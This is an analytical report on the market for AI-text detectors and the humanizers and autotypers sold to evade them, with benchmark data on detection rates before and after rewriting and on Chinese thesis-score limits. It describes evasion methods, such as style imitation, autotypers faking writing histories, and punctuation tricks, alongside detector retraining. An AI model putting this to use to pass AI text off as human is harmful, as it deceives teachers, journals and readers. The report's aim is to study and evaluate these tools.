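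These rules make banks spend more on preventing fraud, but not necessarily on detecting AI. When a fraudster rings a customer at home, the bank cannot hear the call, so a voice detector at the bank is useless. But the bank can see an unusual payment to a new account, and it can delay the payment or check that the account number matches the recipient's name. The new EU regulation extends this check to every transfer. Even on its own phone lines, the bank wants to know whether the caller is the customer, because a human impersonator would lose the bank as much money as a cloned voice. Calling the customer back on their usual number stops both.

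Companies have a stronger case for buying detectors for their own calls. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $3 billion in such losses in 2025, although this total includes frauds that involved no AI. The company normally bears the loss and controls the software its staff use for video calls, so it can both install a detector and benefit from it.

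### Universities that switched detectors off

While investors were funding AI detection, some of its original customers were abandoning it. GradPilot's *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools* lists a dozen American universities that disabled Turnitin's AI detector, including Yale, Johns Hopkins and Northwestern. Vanderbilt did so in August 2023, after estimating that the detector could have mislabelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The trend has continued, and AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (October 2026) describes American universities as turning away from the tools.

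Washington State University cancelled AI detection in February 2026 but kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, the university's memo to instructors, Davis (2026) reports that Turnitin scanned 148,547 pieces of work there in the autumn of 2024, and calculates that a 1% false positive rate would have produced about 1,485 false alarms. This estimate is slightly too high even if the 1% rate is right, because the rate applies only to human-written work and some of the work was presumably AI-written. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached a university hearing board ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result. Those cases took up staff time and distressed students without establishing misconduct.

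Many of the instructors who had to mark the essays still wanted the detector, even though the university had decided that the accusations did it more harm than undetected AI use. A post on the WSU Faculty Senate forum complained that the university had removed the detector mid-semester without warning, leaving staff on online and writing-heavy courses with too little help to deal with widespread unauthorised AI use.

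Universities elsewhere have given similar reasons. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* cites research on detectors' unreliability and their bias against students whose first language is not English. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some South African universities have stopped using detectors and one never started, while many others refuse to treat a detector's result as conclusive.

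Better detectors might win back some of these customers, since much of the evidence against detectors is old. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still cites the 61% false positive rate on TOEFL essays, which came from detectors available in 2023. But Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism checkers, also raises a problem that better accuracy would not fix. A plagiarism checker could show a hearing the copied paragraph and the date of the original, but an AI detector can give only a number, which leaves the student with nothing specific to rebut.

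Other universities left for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania ran a trial of Turnitin's AI detector with 13 workshops for staff and announced that it would keep the tool for 2026–27. It then let the contract lapse on its lawyers' advice, because new terms gave Turnitin a permanent right to use student papers to develop products, including AI. In Britain, the University of Southampton will not renew its Turnitin contract beyond 2026–27 because of similar worries, although the company denies the accusations, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026). A rival with better terms could win such customers, but universities short of money would be harder to win. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) gives budget cuts as one reason for ending the Canadian university's whole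 Turnitin licence, along with privacy, equity and doubts about the tool's usefulness.

Few of Turnitin's customers have dropped its AI detector so far, compared with a total that Undark put at more than 16,000 institutions in 2025. Many of those that did kept the plagiarism checker, so Turnitin lost only their supplement for AI detection. The greater threat to the education market is that universities may stop relying on essays written at home. Goldbach cites research with 244 staff and 91 students, published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE. It found that a significant share of assessments were unsupervised, and that students could complete many of them to a high standard with AI and little effort. In its memo, Washington State tells instructors to redesign their assessments and refers them to the University of Sydney, which separates supervised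 assessments from ones where students may use AI. Neither kind has much need for a detector. However, supervised exams and oral defences take staff time, and universities may keep the essay and the detector as the cheaper option for online courses with hundreds of students.

### Recording how an essay was written

Another option is to keep the essay and record how the student writes it. Grammarly's Authorship tool labels which parts of a document the writer typed, pasted or generated with AI. Turnitin sells an add-on called Clarity, which gives students an editor that keeps a history of their writing for the instructor. If the student uses the editor's built-in chatbot, the history can include her prompts and show whether she asked for proofreading or a whole paragraph.

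Innocent students also have a reason to want software that records their writing process. After a professor in California wrongly accused Nilka Desiree Abbas of using ChatGPT, she photographed her progress on later assignments to prove that the work was hers, Undark reports. An editor that keeps this record automatically would have made the photographs unnecessary. GPTZero's founders are now building their technology into Superhuman's writing tools, which tens of millions of people use. One of them, Edward Tian, told Lichtenberg that detection was an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. A company that sells to writers can charge them for proof of their own work and doesn't need a buyer who doubts them, as a detector vendor does.

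An institution can most easily demand a record of how a text was written when it controls the whole process. A university can require students to write in a particular editor, but a publisher would struggle to require the same of a novelist. Students may also object to software that monitors their writing, especially after the disputes over Turnitin's use of their papers.

A record of the writing process also doesn't prove that the student composed the words, because she can retype a chatbot's essay from her phone. To save time, she can use an autotyper, software that enters the text gradually so that the history resembles a person at work. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports that humanizers and autotypers now beat the checks meant to catch them. A university that replaces its detector with a recording tool therefore still has to keep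 up with companies that sell students ways around that tool.

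## Who pays for evasion

A student who buys a humanizer is protecting herself, while a university buys a detector mainly to protect other people from the effects of cheating. The student would suffer most of the harm from an accusation, and she can check within seconds whether the humanizer worked by running the rewritten essay through a detector. She is therefore eager to buy, though she seldom has much money.

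### Humanizers, autotypers and score checks

Undetectable AI, one of the best-known humanizer vendors, started in 2023. In October 2026, its cheapest plan cost $9.99 a month for 10,000 words, according to the software directory Toolradar. Every plan also includes unlimited AI detection and an autotyper. Stripe, which handles the company's payments, says customers check whether a text is likely to be flagged, then humanize it if necessary.

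At that price, disguising 1,000 words costs about $1. Checking 1,000 words costs 10 cents at GPTZero's entry price, so the writer pays about ten times as much as the teacher. Computing costs explain little of the difference. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (Zheng, 2026) lists commercial language models priced between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens of output. Even the most expensive would produce 1,000 English words for about 3 cents.

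Such a large margin attracts competitors. Shimabukuro, who edits an education technology journal, cites a 2026 survey that found 55 humanizer websites, typically with free access or a cheap plan. Undetectable AI also lets other companies sell its humanizer under their own brands. In June 2026 Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota, released Academic Humanizer, a free set of instructions that anyone can paste into a chatbot. Its web page first offered to "strip the AI tells" from papers and grant proposals, but Ding's team changed the wording to emphasise clarity and voice after people raised concerns. Free tools limit what vendors can charge for an ordinary rewrite. But humanizers vary in quality (*DAMAGE* sorts them into three tiers), and some customers will pay more for a better one.

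Undetectable AI claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026, about as many as GPTZero. Nobody has audited the figure, which may include people who never paid. Karr and colleagues found a guarantee on the company's pricing page that refunds the cost of humanizing text if it is "flagged as not human". A student who fails a course over a 2,000-word essay would recover about $2, so the guarantee costs the company very little and leaves the student with almost all of the risk.

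Students can also pay to see the score their university's AI detector will give their essay. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026), by two English professors in Hong Kong, describes sellers on shopping sites who somehow have access to the same detectors that universities use. A report on a draft costs a few dollars, and some students edit and resubmit until the score looks safe. The sellers offer bulk discounts and subscriptions, and many raise their prices when final essays are due. They also promise that the detector will not store the draft, but some customers complain that it did, and that the university's plagiarism checker then matched their essays to their own earlier drafts.

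A New York Times investigation in June 2026 found TikTok and YouTube full of tutorials promoting humanizers and autotypers to students, Constantin reports. The autotypers spread an essay over several hours and add fake typos, deletions and edits. Tech & Learning's *AI Humanizers* reports that some vendors explicitly promise students that their AI-generated work will escape detection. Large companies are more careful with their wording. Tech Brew's *The AI writing loop is eating itself* notes that Grammarly tells students to use AI "responsibly", while Grammarly's TikTok advertisements urge them to "choose edits that feel true to you". The Times investigation also found that a marketer had created a fictional teaching assistant on TikTok to promote GPTZero, which can itself write a complete paper with citations.

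### When evasion is worth the price

A writer who cares only about her own costs should buy a humanizer if:

(chance of a flag before − chance of a flag after) × cost of a flag > price + loss of quality

The loss of quality covers clumsy sentences, new mistakes and the time it takes to fix them. Suppose that this and the price come to $30 together. The other figures are also invented:

| Writer | Chance of a flag before | Chance after | Cost of a flag | Expected saving | Saving minus $30 |
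|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat with a chatbot's essay | 90% | 40% | $1,000 | $500 | $470 |
| Honest writer | 1% | 0.1% | $1,000 | $9 | −$21 |
| Honest writer with more at stake | 1% | 0.1% | $5,000 | $45 | $15 |

The cheat should buy the humanizer whenever a flag would cost more than $60. The honest writer should buy it only if a flag would cost more than about $3,300, but a delayed degree or a lost visa could easily cost that much. False alarms can therefore lead honest writers to pay for evasion. If the detector's false positive rate were 1 in 10,000, the third writer could save at most 50 cents and would have no reason to buy.

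Few students know a detector's false positive rate, so they act on their own estimate of it. An honest student who has read about false accusations might think she has a 10% chance of being flagged and that a humanizer would cut it to 1%. If a flag would cost her $1,000, she would expect the humanizer to save her $90. News stories about unreliable detectors can therefore increase demand for humanizers even if the detectors have improved.

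A humanizer's value to the cheat depends on how much it lowers his chance of being caught. If the detector caught 88% of humanized essays instead of 40%, the humanizer would save him only $20 and would not be worth buying. If the detector missed every AI-generated essay, he would not need one. Humanizer vendors therefore do best when detectors reliably catch ordinary AI text but often miss humanized text.

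Humanizing one's own writing can also backfire. When Karr and colleagues ran their 306 abstracts from before ChatGPT through Undetectable AI, the number that Pangram flagged rose from zero to one (0.3%), and the number that GPTZero flagged rose from zero to four (1.3%). For a writer with $5,000 at stake, a rise of 1.3 percentage points means an expected loss of $65 on top of the $30. By contrast, humanizing abstracts from 2023 to 2025 cut Pangram's flags from 14.9% to 3.3% and GPTZero's from 8.9% to 1.5%, though some of those authors may have used AI.

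An honest student who uses a humanizer can no longer truthfully say that she wrote every sentence herself. If her school bans AI, she has broken the rule she feared being accused of breaking. Her risk of detection may also grow, since Pangram is working on ways to identify humanized text, according to its chief executive.

Students who polish their essays with AI at schools that allow it may have the best honest reason to buy a humanizer. In the same experiment, running the AI-polished versions of the older abstracts through Undetectable AI cut the share that Pangram flagged from 64% to 3%. If their school treats flags as evidence of cheating, these students face nearly the same risk as students who cheat and gain about as much from a humanizer.

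### The Chinese thesis market

In China, many students must pass an AI-detection check to graduate. Rest of World reported in 2025 that more than a dozen universities had capped the share of AI-generated content in final papers at between 15% and 40%. Students who exceed the limit risk delayed graduation or expulsion. In *Universities' AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* (Hu and Zhang, 2026), dozens of students from the class of 2026 described limits of 20% to 40% for undergraduates and often stricter ones for postgraduates.

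With a degree at stake, even honest students have a strong reason to pay. Yanzi, a business student from Shandong, wrote her own thesis and tested it with a detector from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's leading academic database company. The detector classified over 30% of the thesis as AI-generated. She rewrote it line by line, but it still failed, so four days before the deadline she paid 16 yuan ($2) for a tool that promised to get it through. Wen Suyu, a student in Guangdong, bought help although her university had not yet introduced a detector. Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Students, the New Tactic Against AI Checks* recounts that she feared a spot check in 2024, paid 40 yuan for scores from two detectors, and spent eight hours lowering one score from 17% to 14%. She then paid 360 yuan ($50) to PaperPass, which lowered it to 7% but returned text that "did not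 resemble human language at all".

Zheng compares what Chinese companies charge for detection with what language models charge for output. CNKI's detector costs $641 per million tokens, which is 26 times the price of output from the most expensive model on the list and 6,410 times that of the cheapest. Zheng concludes that students and universities pay very high prices for detectors whose reliability no one has independently audited. But the price of a model's output is only part of a humanizer vendor's costs, and students pay far more than that for a rewrite. Converting all the prices to yuan per 1,000 Chinese characters makes them easier to compare:

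| Service | Yuan per 1,000 characters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Output from a commercial language model | less than 0.12 | Zheng |
| Detection by PaperPass | 1.5 | Zheng |
| Detection by Wanfang or Chongqing VIP | 2 | Zheng |
| Detection by CNKI | 3 | Zheng |
| Rewriting by PaperPass, 2024 | about 12 | Sixth Tone |
| Rewriting by sellers on Taobao to get a 40% score below 10%, 2024 | 15 | Sixth Tone |
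| The same, to get it below 5%, 2024 | 18 | Sixth Tone |

Rewriting therefore cost students four to twelve times as much as detection, although the rewriting prices are older and have probably fallen. The sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, charge according to the score they promise. When a university sets a numerical limit, they can sell a score that meets it. Giray (2026) similarly argues in *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity* that arbitrary limits on AI percentages lead students and researchers to use humanizers to comply with the rules.

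Buyers often get poor value. China Daily describes a woman who paid 3,000 yuan to lower her thesis's score from 70% to the required 20%. Her university's detector still gave it 60%, and she could not reach the seller. This happens partly because detectors disagree. Before Wen had her thesis rewritten, it scored 17% on one detector and almost 0% on another, so a seller can honestly report a low score and the university's detector can still give a higher one. Students respond by paying for more checks. One postgraduate spent 780 yuan ($110) on revisions and retests after a detector flagged descriptions of experiments the student had done personally.

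The score limit also harms the theses. A law graduate in Zhejiang told Hu and Zhang that supervisors rarely suggest substantial changes to a final draft, because even a small edit could push the score over the limit. Yet the limit does not reliably stop cheating. The reporters submitted an article written entirely by DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to several commercial detectors, and one scored it 0%. Some methods of evasion are free. A literature student called Xiaobing found that replacing full stops with commas lowered her thesis's score by more than 20%.

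Some companies sell both detection and rewriting. When Wen used the detectors of CNKI and Chongqing VIP in 2024, neither company offered to lower her score. By 2025, according to Rest of World, Chongqing VIP and PaperPass both sold services to reduce AI scores. Chinese universities rely mostly on CNKI, Wanfang and Chongqing VIP, so Chongqing VIP can earn money from a student by flagging her thesis and then by rewriting it. Universities could stop this by refusing to use detectors from companies that sell rewriting, but they have little financial reason to do so while students pay for the repeated checks and the rewrites.

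### Companies that sell both

The conflict of interest is most obvious when the detector is a sham. In March 2026, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP identified three detectors that wrongly classified human writing as AI-generated and tried to make money from the mistake, according to The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026). One of them, JustDone AI, gave a human-written report about the US-Iran war a score of 88% AI and offered to remove the traces for up to $9.99. A site like this makes an honest writer think she is at high risk of being flagged, so she will pay more to reduce that risk. It doesn't need a working humanizer, because its own detector can give the new version a better score.

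A genuine humanizer vendor has a milder form of the same incentive. If Undetectable AI's detector flags a visitor's essay, even wrongly, the visitor has a reason to subscribe. The company also loses customers if its detector passes essays that a professor's detector then flags. Both incentives favour a low threshold for flagging text as AI-generated. Pangram, by contrast, treats false alarms as ten times worse than misses.

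Large writing companies sell humanizers as editing tools. QuillBot, which claims more than 30 million monthly users, offers a detector alongside a humanizer that is free for up to 125 words and unlimited for paying customers. It presents the humanizer as a way to make language more natural and urges users to follow their institution's rules. Grammarly states that its humanizer is not meant to bypass detectors, according to Shimabukuro, but Constantin reports that the Grammarly app will rewrite phrases that might trigger a detector. Many people do want help with stiff prose, including researchers writing in a second language, and the same rewrite can serve them and cheats equally well, so a company can sell to both without distinguishing between them.

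Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, moved further into detection when it agreed to buy GPTZero in June 2026. The companies did not disclose the price, but The Next Web's *A Princeton grad's $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman* cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that GPTZero was worth more than $88 million, or about three times its annual recurring revenue. Superhuman already had a detector, which its announcement calls one of its fastest-growing products. The company argues that detectors trained on different data detect different things, so using both gives a more complete assessment. The Next Web considers reach a bigger reason for the deal, because Superhuman can put GPTZero into an assistant that works across a million apps and websites. GPTZero's co-founder Edward Tian hopes Superhuman's resources will help the team build features it could not build alone, such as detecting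 AI in email inboxes, according to BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero*.

The Next Web objects that Superhuman now sells "the poison and the antidote". Grammarly can generate a text, humanize it and check it for AI, and the company earns money at each step. This is more worrying because Grammarly is a much larger business than GPTZero, with more than $700 million in annual revenue, about a third of it from education, compared with $30 million. If better detection discouraged people from using AI to write and cost Grammarly even 5% of its revenue, the loss would exceed GPTZero's entire revenue.

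Superhuman replies that readers and writers both need to know where a text came from. Readers also want to know whether it is accurate, and writers want to be sure that their work reflects their own voice. This is a good argument for selling detectors to both groups, and a better one for tools such as Grammarly's Authorship and GPTZero's Replay, which record how a document was written. It is a poor argument for selling a humanizer, which makes a text's origin harder for readers to discover. Superhuman could reduce the conflict by having Authorship label every passage its humanizer has rewritten.

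Constantin reports that Jenny Maxwell, who runs Superhuman's education business, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". Superhuman sells writing records, so this view suits its business, but it also gives the company less reason to invest in catching humanized text.

None of this shows that Superhuman has weakened its detectors. Grammarly's detector ranks highly on RAID, a public benchmark, although the company also sells a humanizer. A poor overall score would drive away schools, which can easily switch to a rival. Schools would be less likely to notice if a detector missed only the output of Grammarly's own humanizer. Anyone could test for this by running text from Grammarly's humanizer and from other humanizers through both GPTZero and an independent detector such as Pangram, then comparing how much each detector's miss rate rises on Grammarly's text.

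## How accurate detectors are before and after rewriting

The leading commercial detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI text, and they catch nearly all AI text that hasn't been rewritten, which humanizer vendors need them to do. Their accuracy on rewritten text is much less clear. Researchers have found everything from near-perfect detection to near-total failure, sometimes with the same humanizer.

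### Text that nobody has rewritten

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free classifier, based on the RoBERTa language model, that OpenAI had trained to recognise the output of its early model GPT-2. They used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 CVs and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage.

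Even with the best threshold for each genre, the free classifier wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages. The commercial products did far better. In their worst genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of human passages, Originality.ai 2.2% and Pangram 0.8%. With the genre and AI model each handled worst, GPTZero missed 7.0% of AI passages, Originality.ai 4.5% and Pangram 2.0%. All of these worst results came from reviews, the shortest texts in the test.

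Detectors do even worse on passages of under 50 words. GPTZero missed between 7% and 20% of the very short AI-written restaurant reviews, depending on which model wrote them, and Pangram missed up to 7%. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the short texts. Screening for AI text is therefore harder for a review site than for a university, because many reviews are only a sentence or two long.

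These figures are close to a best case. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the human passages from the AI ones, then measured the errors on those same passages. This made a large difference for Originality.ai, which missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 when the threshold was fixed at 0.5. A buyer can tune a threshold this way only if it has a few hundred texts of known origin. Pangram's detector may also have been trained on some of the human passages. The novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, and *DAMAGE*, a paper by Pangram's researchers, lists Project Gutenberg among their training data.

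The same test shows why GPTZero could not meet a 0.5% cap on false positives. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it must have given nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1. The human passages it wrongly flagged scored as high as the AI texts, so a threshold high enough to clear them would have cleared the AI texts too. Originality.ai could meet the cap, but then missed 0.8% to 23% of AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them. Pangram missed less than 0.4%.

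Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial products in June 2026, using each one's default verdict, as most customers would. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, published before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another 297 passages from basic prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram caught all 297 AI passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

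Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19 of them, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. In the earlier test, with a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human text but missed far more AI text. The company may have made its detector more sensitive since then, but the two tests also used different texts.

A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 495 independent passages. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its sample is weaker evidence than 495 independent passages would be. The result is compatible with both Pangram's advertised rate of one error in 10,000 and a rate 50 times higher.

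### AI text in a particular author's style

Epoch AI also showed each model five passages by one of the 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. This needs no special software, but it was enough to get a substantial share of the text past all three detectors:

| Share of AI passages missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, all genres | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
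| Imitation, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitation, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitation, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Imitation, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, missing 16 of 33. The sample is small, but all three detectors were weakest on scientific writing, so a journal could not solve the problem by changing vendor. Scientific prose is probably hard to classify because its conventions leave less room for the habits that distinguish writers from each other and from models.

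These rates count a "Mixed" verdict as a miss. If "Mixed" counts as a detection instead, because it prompts an editor to look more closely, GPTZero's miss rate on imitations falls from 10.8% to 8.8%, and Pangram's falls further. Even so, the method is free and lets 24% to 29% of scientific imitations avoid a clear "AI" verdict, which limits what a humanizer vendor can charge scientists.

### Text that AI has polished

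The 306 abstracts from 2013–15 that Karr and colleagues ran through Pangram and GPTZero were part of a larger test. It also included 336 abstracts from 2023–25, and both sets covered chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract. It polished the abstract on its own, polished it again with the full article to hand, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers then ran all of these versions through the humanizer Undetectable AI. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged:

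| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished from the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Polished with the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions after humanizing | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Pangram was better than GPTZero at catching abstracts that AI wrote from scratch, but it also flagged many more that AI had only polished. Both results come from its sensitivity to AI wording. A journal that bans AI would therefore prefer Pangram, while a university that allows polishing might get fewer unwanted flags from GPTZero. Neither detector can determine from the wording who did the research or came up with the ideas.

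GPTZero missed about 15% of Karr's new abstracts but only one of 99 scientific passages from basic prompts in Epoch AI's test. Karr's texts were shorter, averaging about 180 words, and Gemini had a real article to draw on. A detector's accuracy on AI text can therefore vary a lot with the text's length and the material the model received.

Pangram flagged 2.1% of the original chemistry abstracts from 2023–25 and 26.6% of the theology ones. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, which suggests that recent theologians use more AI. Karr and colleagues instead see the gap between subjects as evidence that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. Detectors do react more strongly to edited theology, since Pangram flagged 92% of the recent theology abstracts after polishing and 74% of the chemistry ones, but that difference is much too small to account for a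 thirteenfold gap in the originals.

### Humanized text

After Undetectable AI had rewritten the abstracts, both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI versions. Jabarian and Imas had a very different result with another humanizer, StealthGPT. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's texts that each detector missed before and after StealthGPT rewrote them:

| Genre | Average words in human original | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
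|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 5.0% → 67.0% | 1.5% → 4.1% | 0.5% → 4.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 5.0% → 64.0% | 4.3% → 3.5% | 0% → 2.0% |
| Blogs | 199 | 3.0% → 58.5% | 2.1% → 4.1% | 0% → 0.5% |
| News | 460 | 1.7% → 56.7% | 1.0% → 4.4% | 0.3% → 3.7% |
| CVs | 790 | 0% → 65.6% | 0% → 4.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 3.2% → 77.3% | 0.2% → 2.9% | 0% → 0% |

GPTZero missed most of the rewritten texts in every genre. Originality.ai did well, but it missed about a fifth of the humanized restaurant reviews by GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Pangram missed no more than 5% of the texts for any model and genre. A student who used StealthGPT in 2025 would therefore probably have evaded GPTZero, but almost certainly not Pangram. Students often don't know which detector their professor will use, or whether the humanizer has been tested against it.

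Pangram's researchers explain in *DAMAGE* how a vendor can train a detector to resist humanizers. They bought a basic one-month subscription to each of several tools and ran both human and AI documents through them. They then labelled each rewritten document according to who had written the original, so that the classifier would learn to ignore the humanizer's changes. These examples made up less than 1% of the training data. The researchers compared a version of their detector trained in this way with one that had never seen humanized text, using student essays and each detector's default threshold:

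| Detector | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram's, without humanized training data | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's, with humanized training data | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

The training closed most of the gap, but it also made false positives about 12 times as common. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and 1,000 of them are AI-written and humanized. Pangram's original detector would catch 731 of these and wrongly flag 24 essays that students wrote themselves. The version with the extra training would catch 975 and wrongly flag 306. The university would catch 244 more cheats but falsely accuse 282 more students. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the extra training would do far more harm than good.

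For the training data, the researchers used only humanizers whose output read well. When they added humanizers that produce clumsy or nonsensical text, the false positive rate rose to 6%. If a classifier learns to associate bad English with AI, it will presumably flag more people who write that way.

Pangram (2025) tested its commercial detector on 20 humanizers and paraphrasers in August 2025 and reported catching more than 90% of the output from each. The lowest rate was 90.3%, for Undetectable AI. The company said several of its internal models could catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it would not release them because they flagged too much human writing. Humanizers therefore benefit from vendors' caution about false positives, because a vendor that wants to reassure teachers has to let some humanized text through even when it has models that could catch it.

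Pangram's researchers also attacked their own detector. They collected humanized texts that had slipped past it and trained a version of GPT-4o to rewrite essays in the same way. The detector still caught 93.2% of the results at its default threshold. This is encouraging, but the company that sells the detector designed the attack and ran only one round of it. A humanizer vendor could keep retraining its model for as long as customers paid.

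### One humanizer, two opposite results

The humanizer Undetectable AI evaded both detectors in Karr's paper of August 2026, but it was the least successful of 11 commercial humanizers in the October round of the AI Humanizer Benchmark, a public monthly leaderboard. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) analysed that round in *Humanized but Still True?*. The benchmark uses 33 AI-written texts, including essays, blog posts, business emails, marketing copy and news articles. Each humanizer rewrites all of them, and seven commercial detectors then estimate the probability that a person wrote each result.

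On average, the seven detectors put the probability that a rewritten text was human at 0.13 for Undetectable AI, 0.60 for StealthGPT and 0.96 for the most successful tool. The two detectors in Karr's study, however, classified nearly all of Undetectable AI's rewrites as human.

The different ways of measuring success can't explain this. Karr and colleagues counted texts below a threshold, whereas the benchmark averages probabilities, but Pangram's average AI score on the recent abstracts in Karr's study was 0.03 to 0.04 after humanizing, which corresponds to a human-probability of about 0.96. If one of the seven detectors in October had averaged 0.96 and the other six had averaged 0, the overall average would have been 0.96 / 7, or about 0.14. The actual average was slightly lower, so every detector in the benchmark must have done better against Undetectable AI in October than Pangram did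 in Karr's study.

Wang and colleagues do not name the seven detectors, so Pangram and GPTZero may not have been among them. If so, the two findings would not directly conflict, since a humanizer can evade some detectors but not others. But the seven were not especially hard to evade. On the same source texts and in the same month, they rated another humanizer's output 96% likely to be human.

The type of text may account for part of the difference. Karr's abstracts are dense academic prose, and Epoch AI found that detectors missed far more AI text in scientific writing than in fiction or blogs. However, genre had a limited effect on humanized text in Jabarian and Imas's test. Across genres, GPTZero missed between 57% and 77% of the humanized Claude Opus 4 texts, and Pangram never missed more than 4%. Genre would need a much larger effect to turn a 96% failure rate into reliable detection.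 No published test has run Undetectable AI on both kinds of text with the same detectors.

Different settings may also explain why the results differ. Karr and colleagues used version 11 of Undetectable AI and chose its "Balanced", "Doctorate" and "Article" options, which suited academic abstracts. The benchmark may have used a different version or options that suited its texts less well. Neither study varied the settings, so we can't tell how much they matter.

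The best-supported explanation is that detectors changed between the two tests. Karr's paper appeared in August but used Pangram 3.2, which Thai (2026) announced on 27 February in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*. Version 3.3 followed in May and, according to Pangram, caught twice as many commercially humanized texts. Pangram 4 came out in August, with a detection rate of 98.83% across 13 common humanizers, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. Pangram offered the version 3 models only until 30 September, so if the October benchmark included Pangram, it probably tested a detector two versions newer than the one Karr tested.

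The company's figures also suggest that humanizers had overtaken its detector before then. If version 3.3 caught twice as many humanized texts as 3.2, 3.2 can have caught at most half of them. In August 2025 Pangram had reported catching over 90% of every tool's output, so either the humanizers had improved considerably by early 2026 or the company had moved to a much harder test. Karr's near-total failure rate is consistent with this, because it comes from a time when the humanizer was ahead.

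All the figures for Pangram come from its seller, and nothing comparable is available for the other detectors in the benchmark. Running Karr's humanized abstracts through today's detectors would be fairly cheap and could settle the matter. A high detection rate would show that the detectors had improved, while a low one would point to the type of text, the settings or a later change to the humanizer.

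A popular humanizer such as Undetectable AI is also an obvious target for detector vendors, because a month's subscription gives them enough examples to start retraining. Its success in the spring may have prompted vendors to retrain against it, contributing to its failure in the autumn. A student who picks a humanizer because of a published test could easily be relying on an outdated result.

Staying ahead also costs buyers money. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas calculated that Pangram charged about 5 cents to check a novel excerpt of nearly 1,000 words. The Decoder reports that programmatic access to Pangram 4 costs 5 cents per 100 words, or 50 cents per 1,000. That is half what Undetectable AI's cheapest plan charges to disguise the same amount of text, up from about a twentieth a year earlier.

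### What rewriting does to the text

Text that escapes detection after rewriting may still be worse than the chatbot's original. In early 2025, *DAMAGE* put StealthGPT in its top tier for quality and Undetectable AI in its lowest, describing the latter's output as poorly written text at an elementary school level, with added typos. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether the original or the humanized version was more fluent. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the top tier of tools and under 3% for the lowest.

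Some humanizers work by swapping words for supposed synonyms. Pangram's examples include "bosom peril" for breast cancer and an essay that mentioned "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." The company says that most of the humanized text its detector missed in 2025 was so garbled that it barely resembled English. If so, those misses matter less, because a human reader would catch them.

Factual errors are harder to notice. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to check whether rewriting preserved numbers, dates, names and quoted passages. In the October benchmark, 20 of the 33 source texts contained at least one such detail. Every humanizer changed or dropped a detail in at least 7 of those 20 texts (35%), and the worst did so in 13 (65%).

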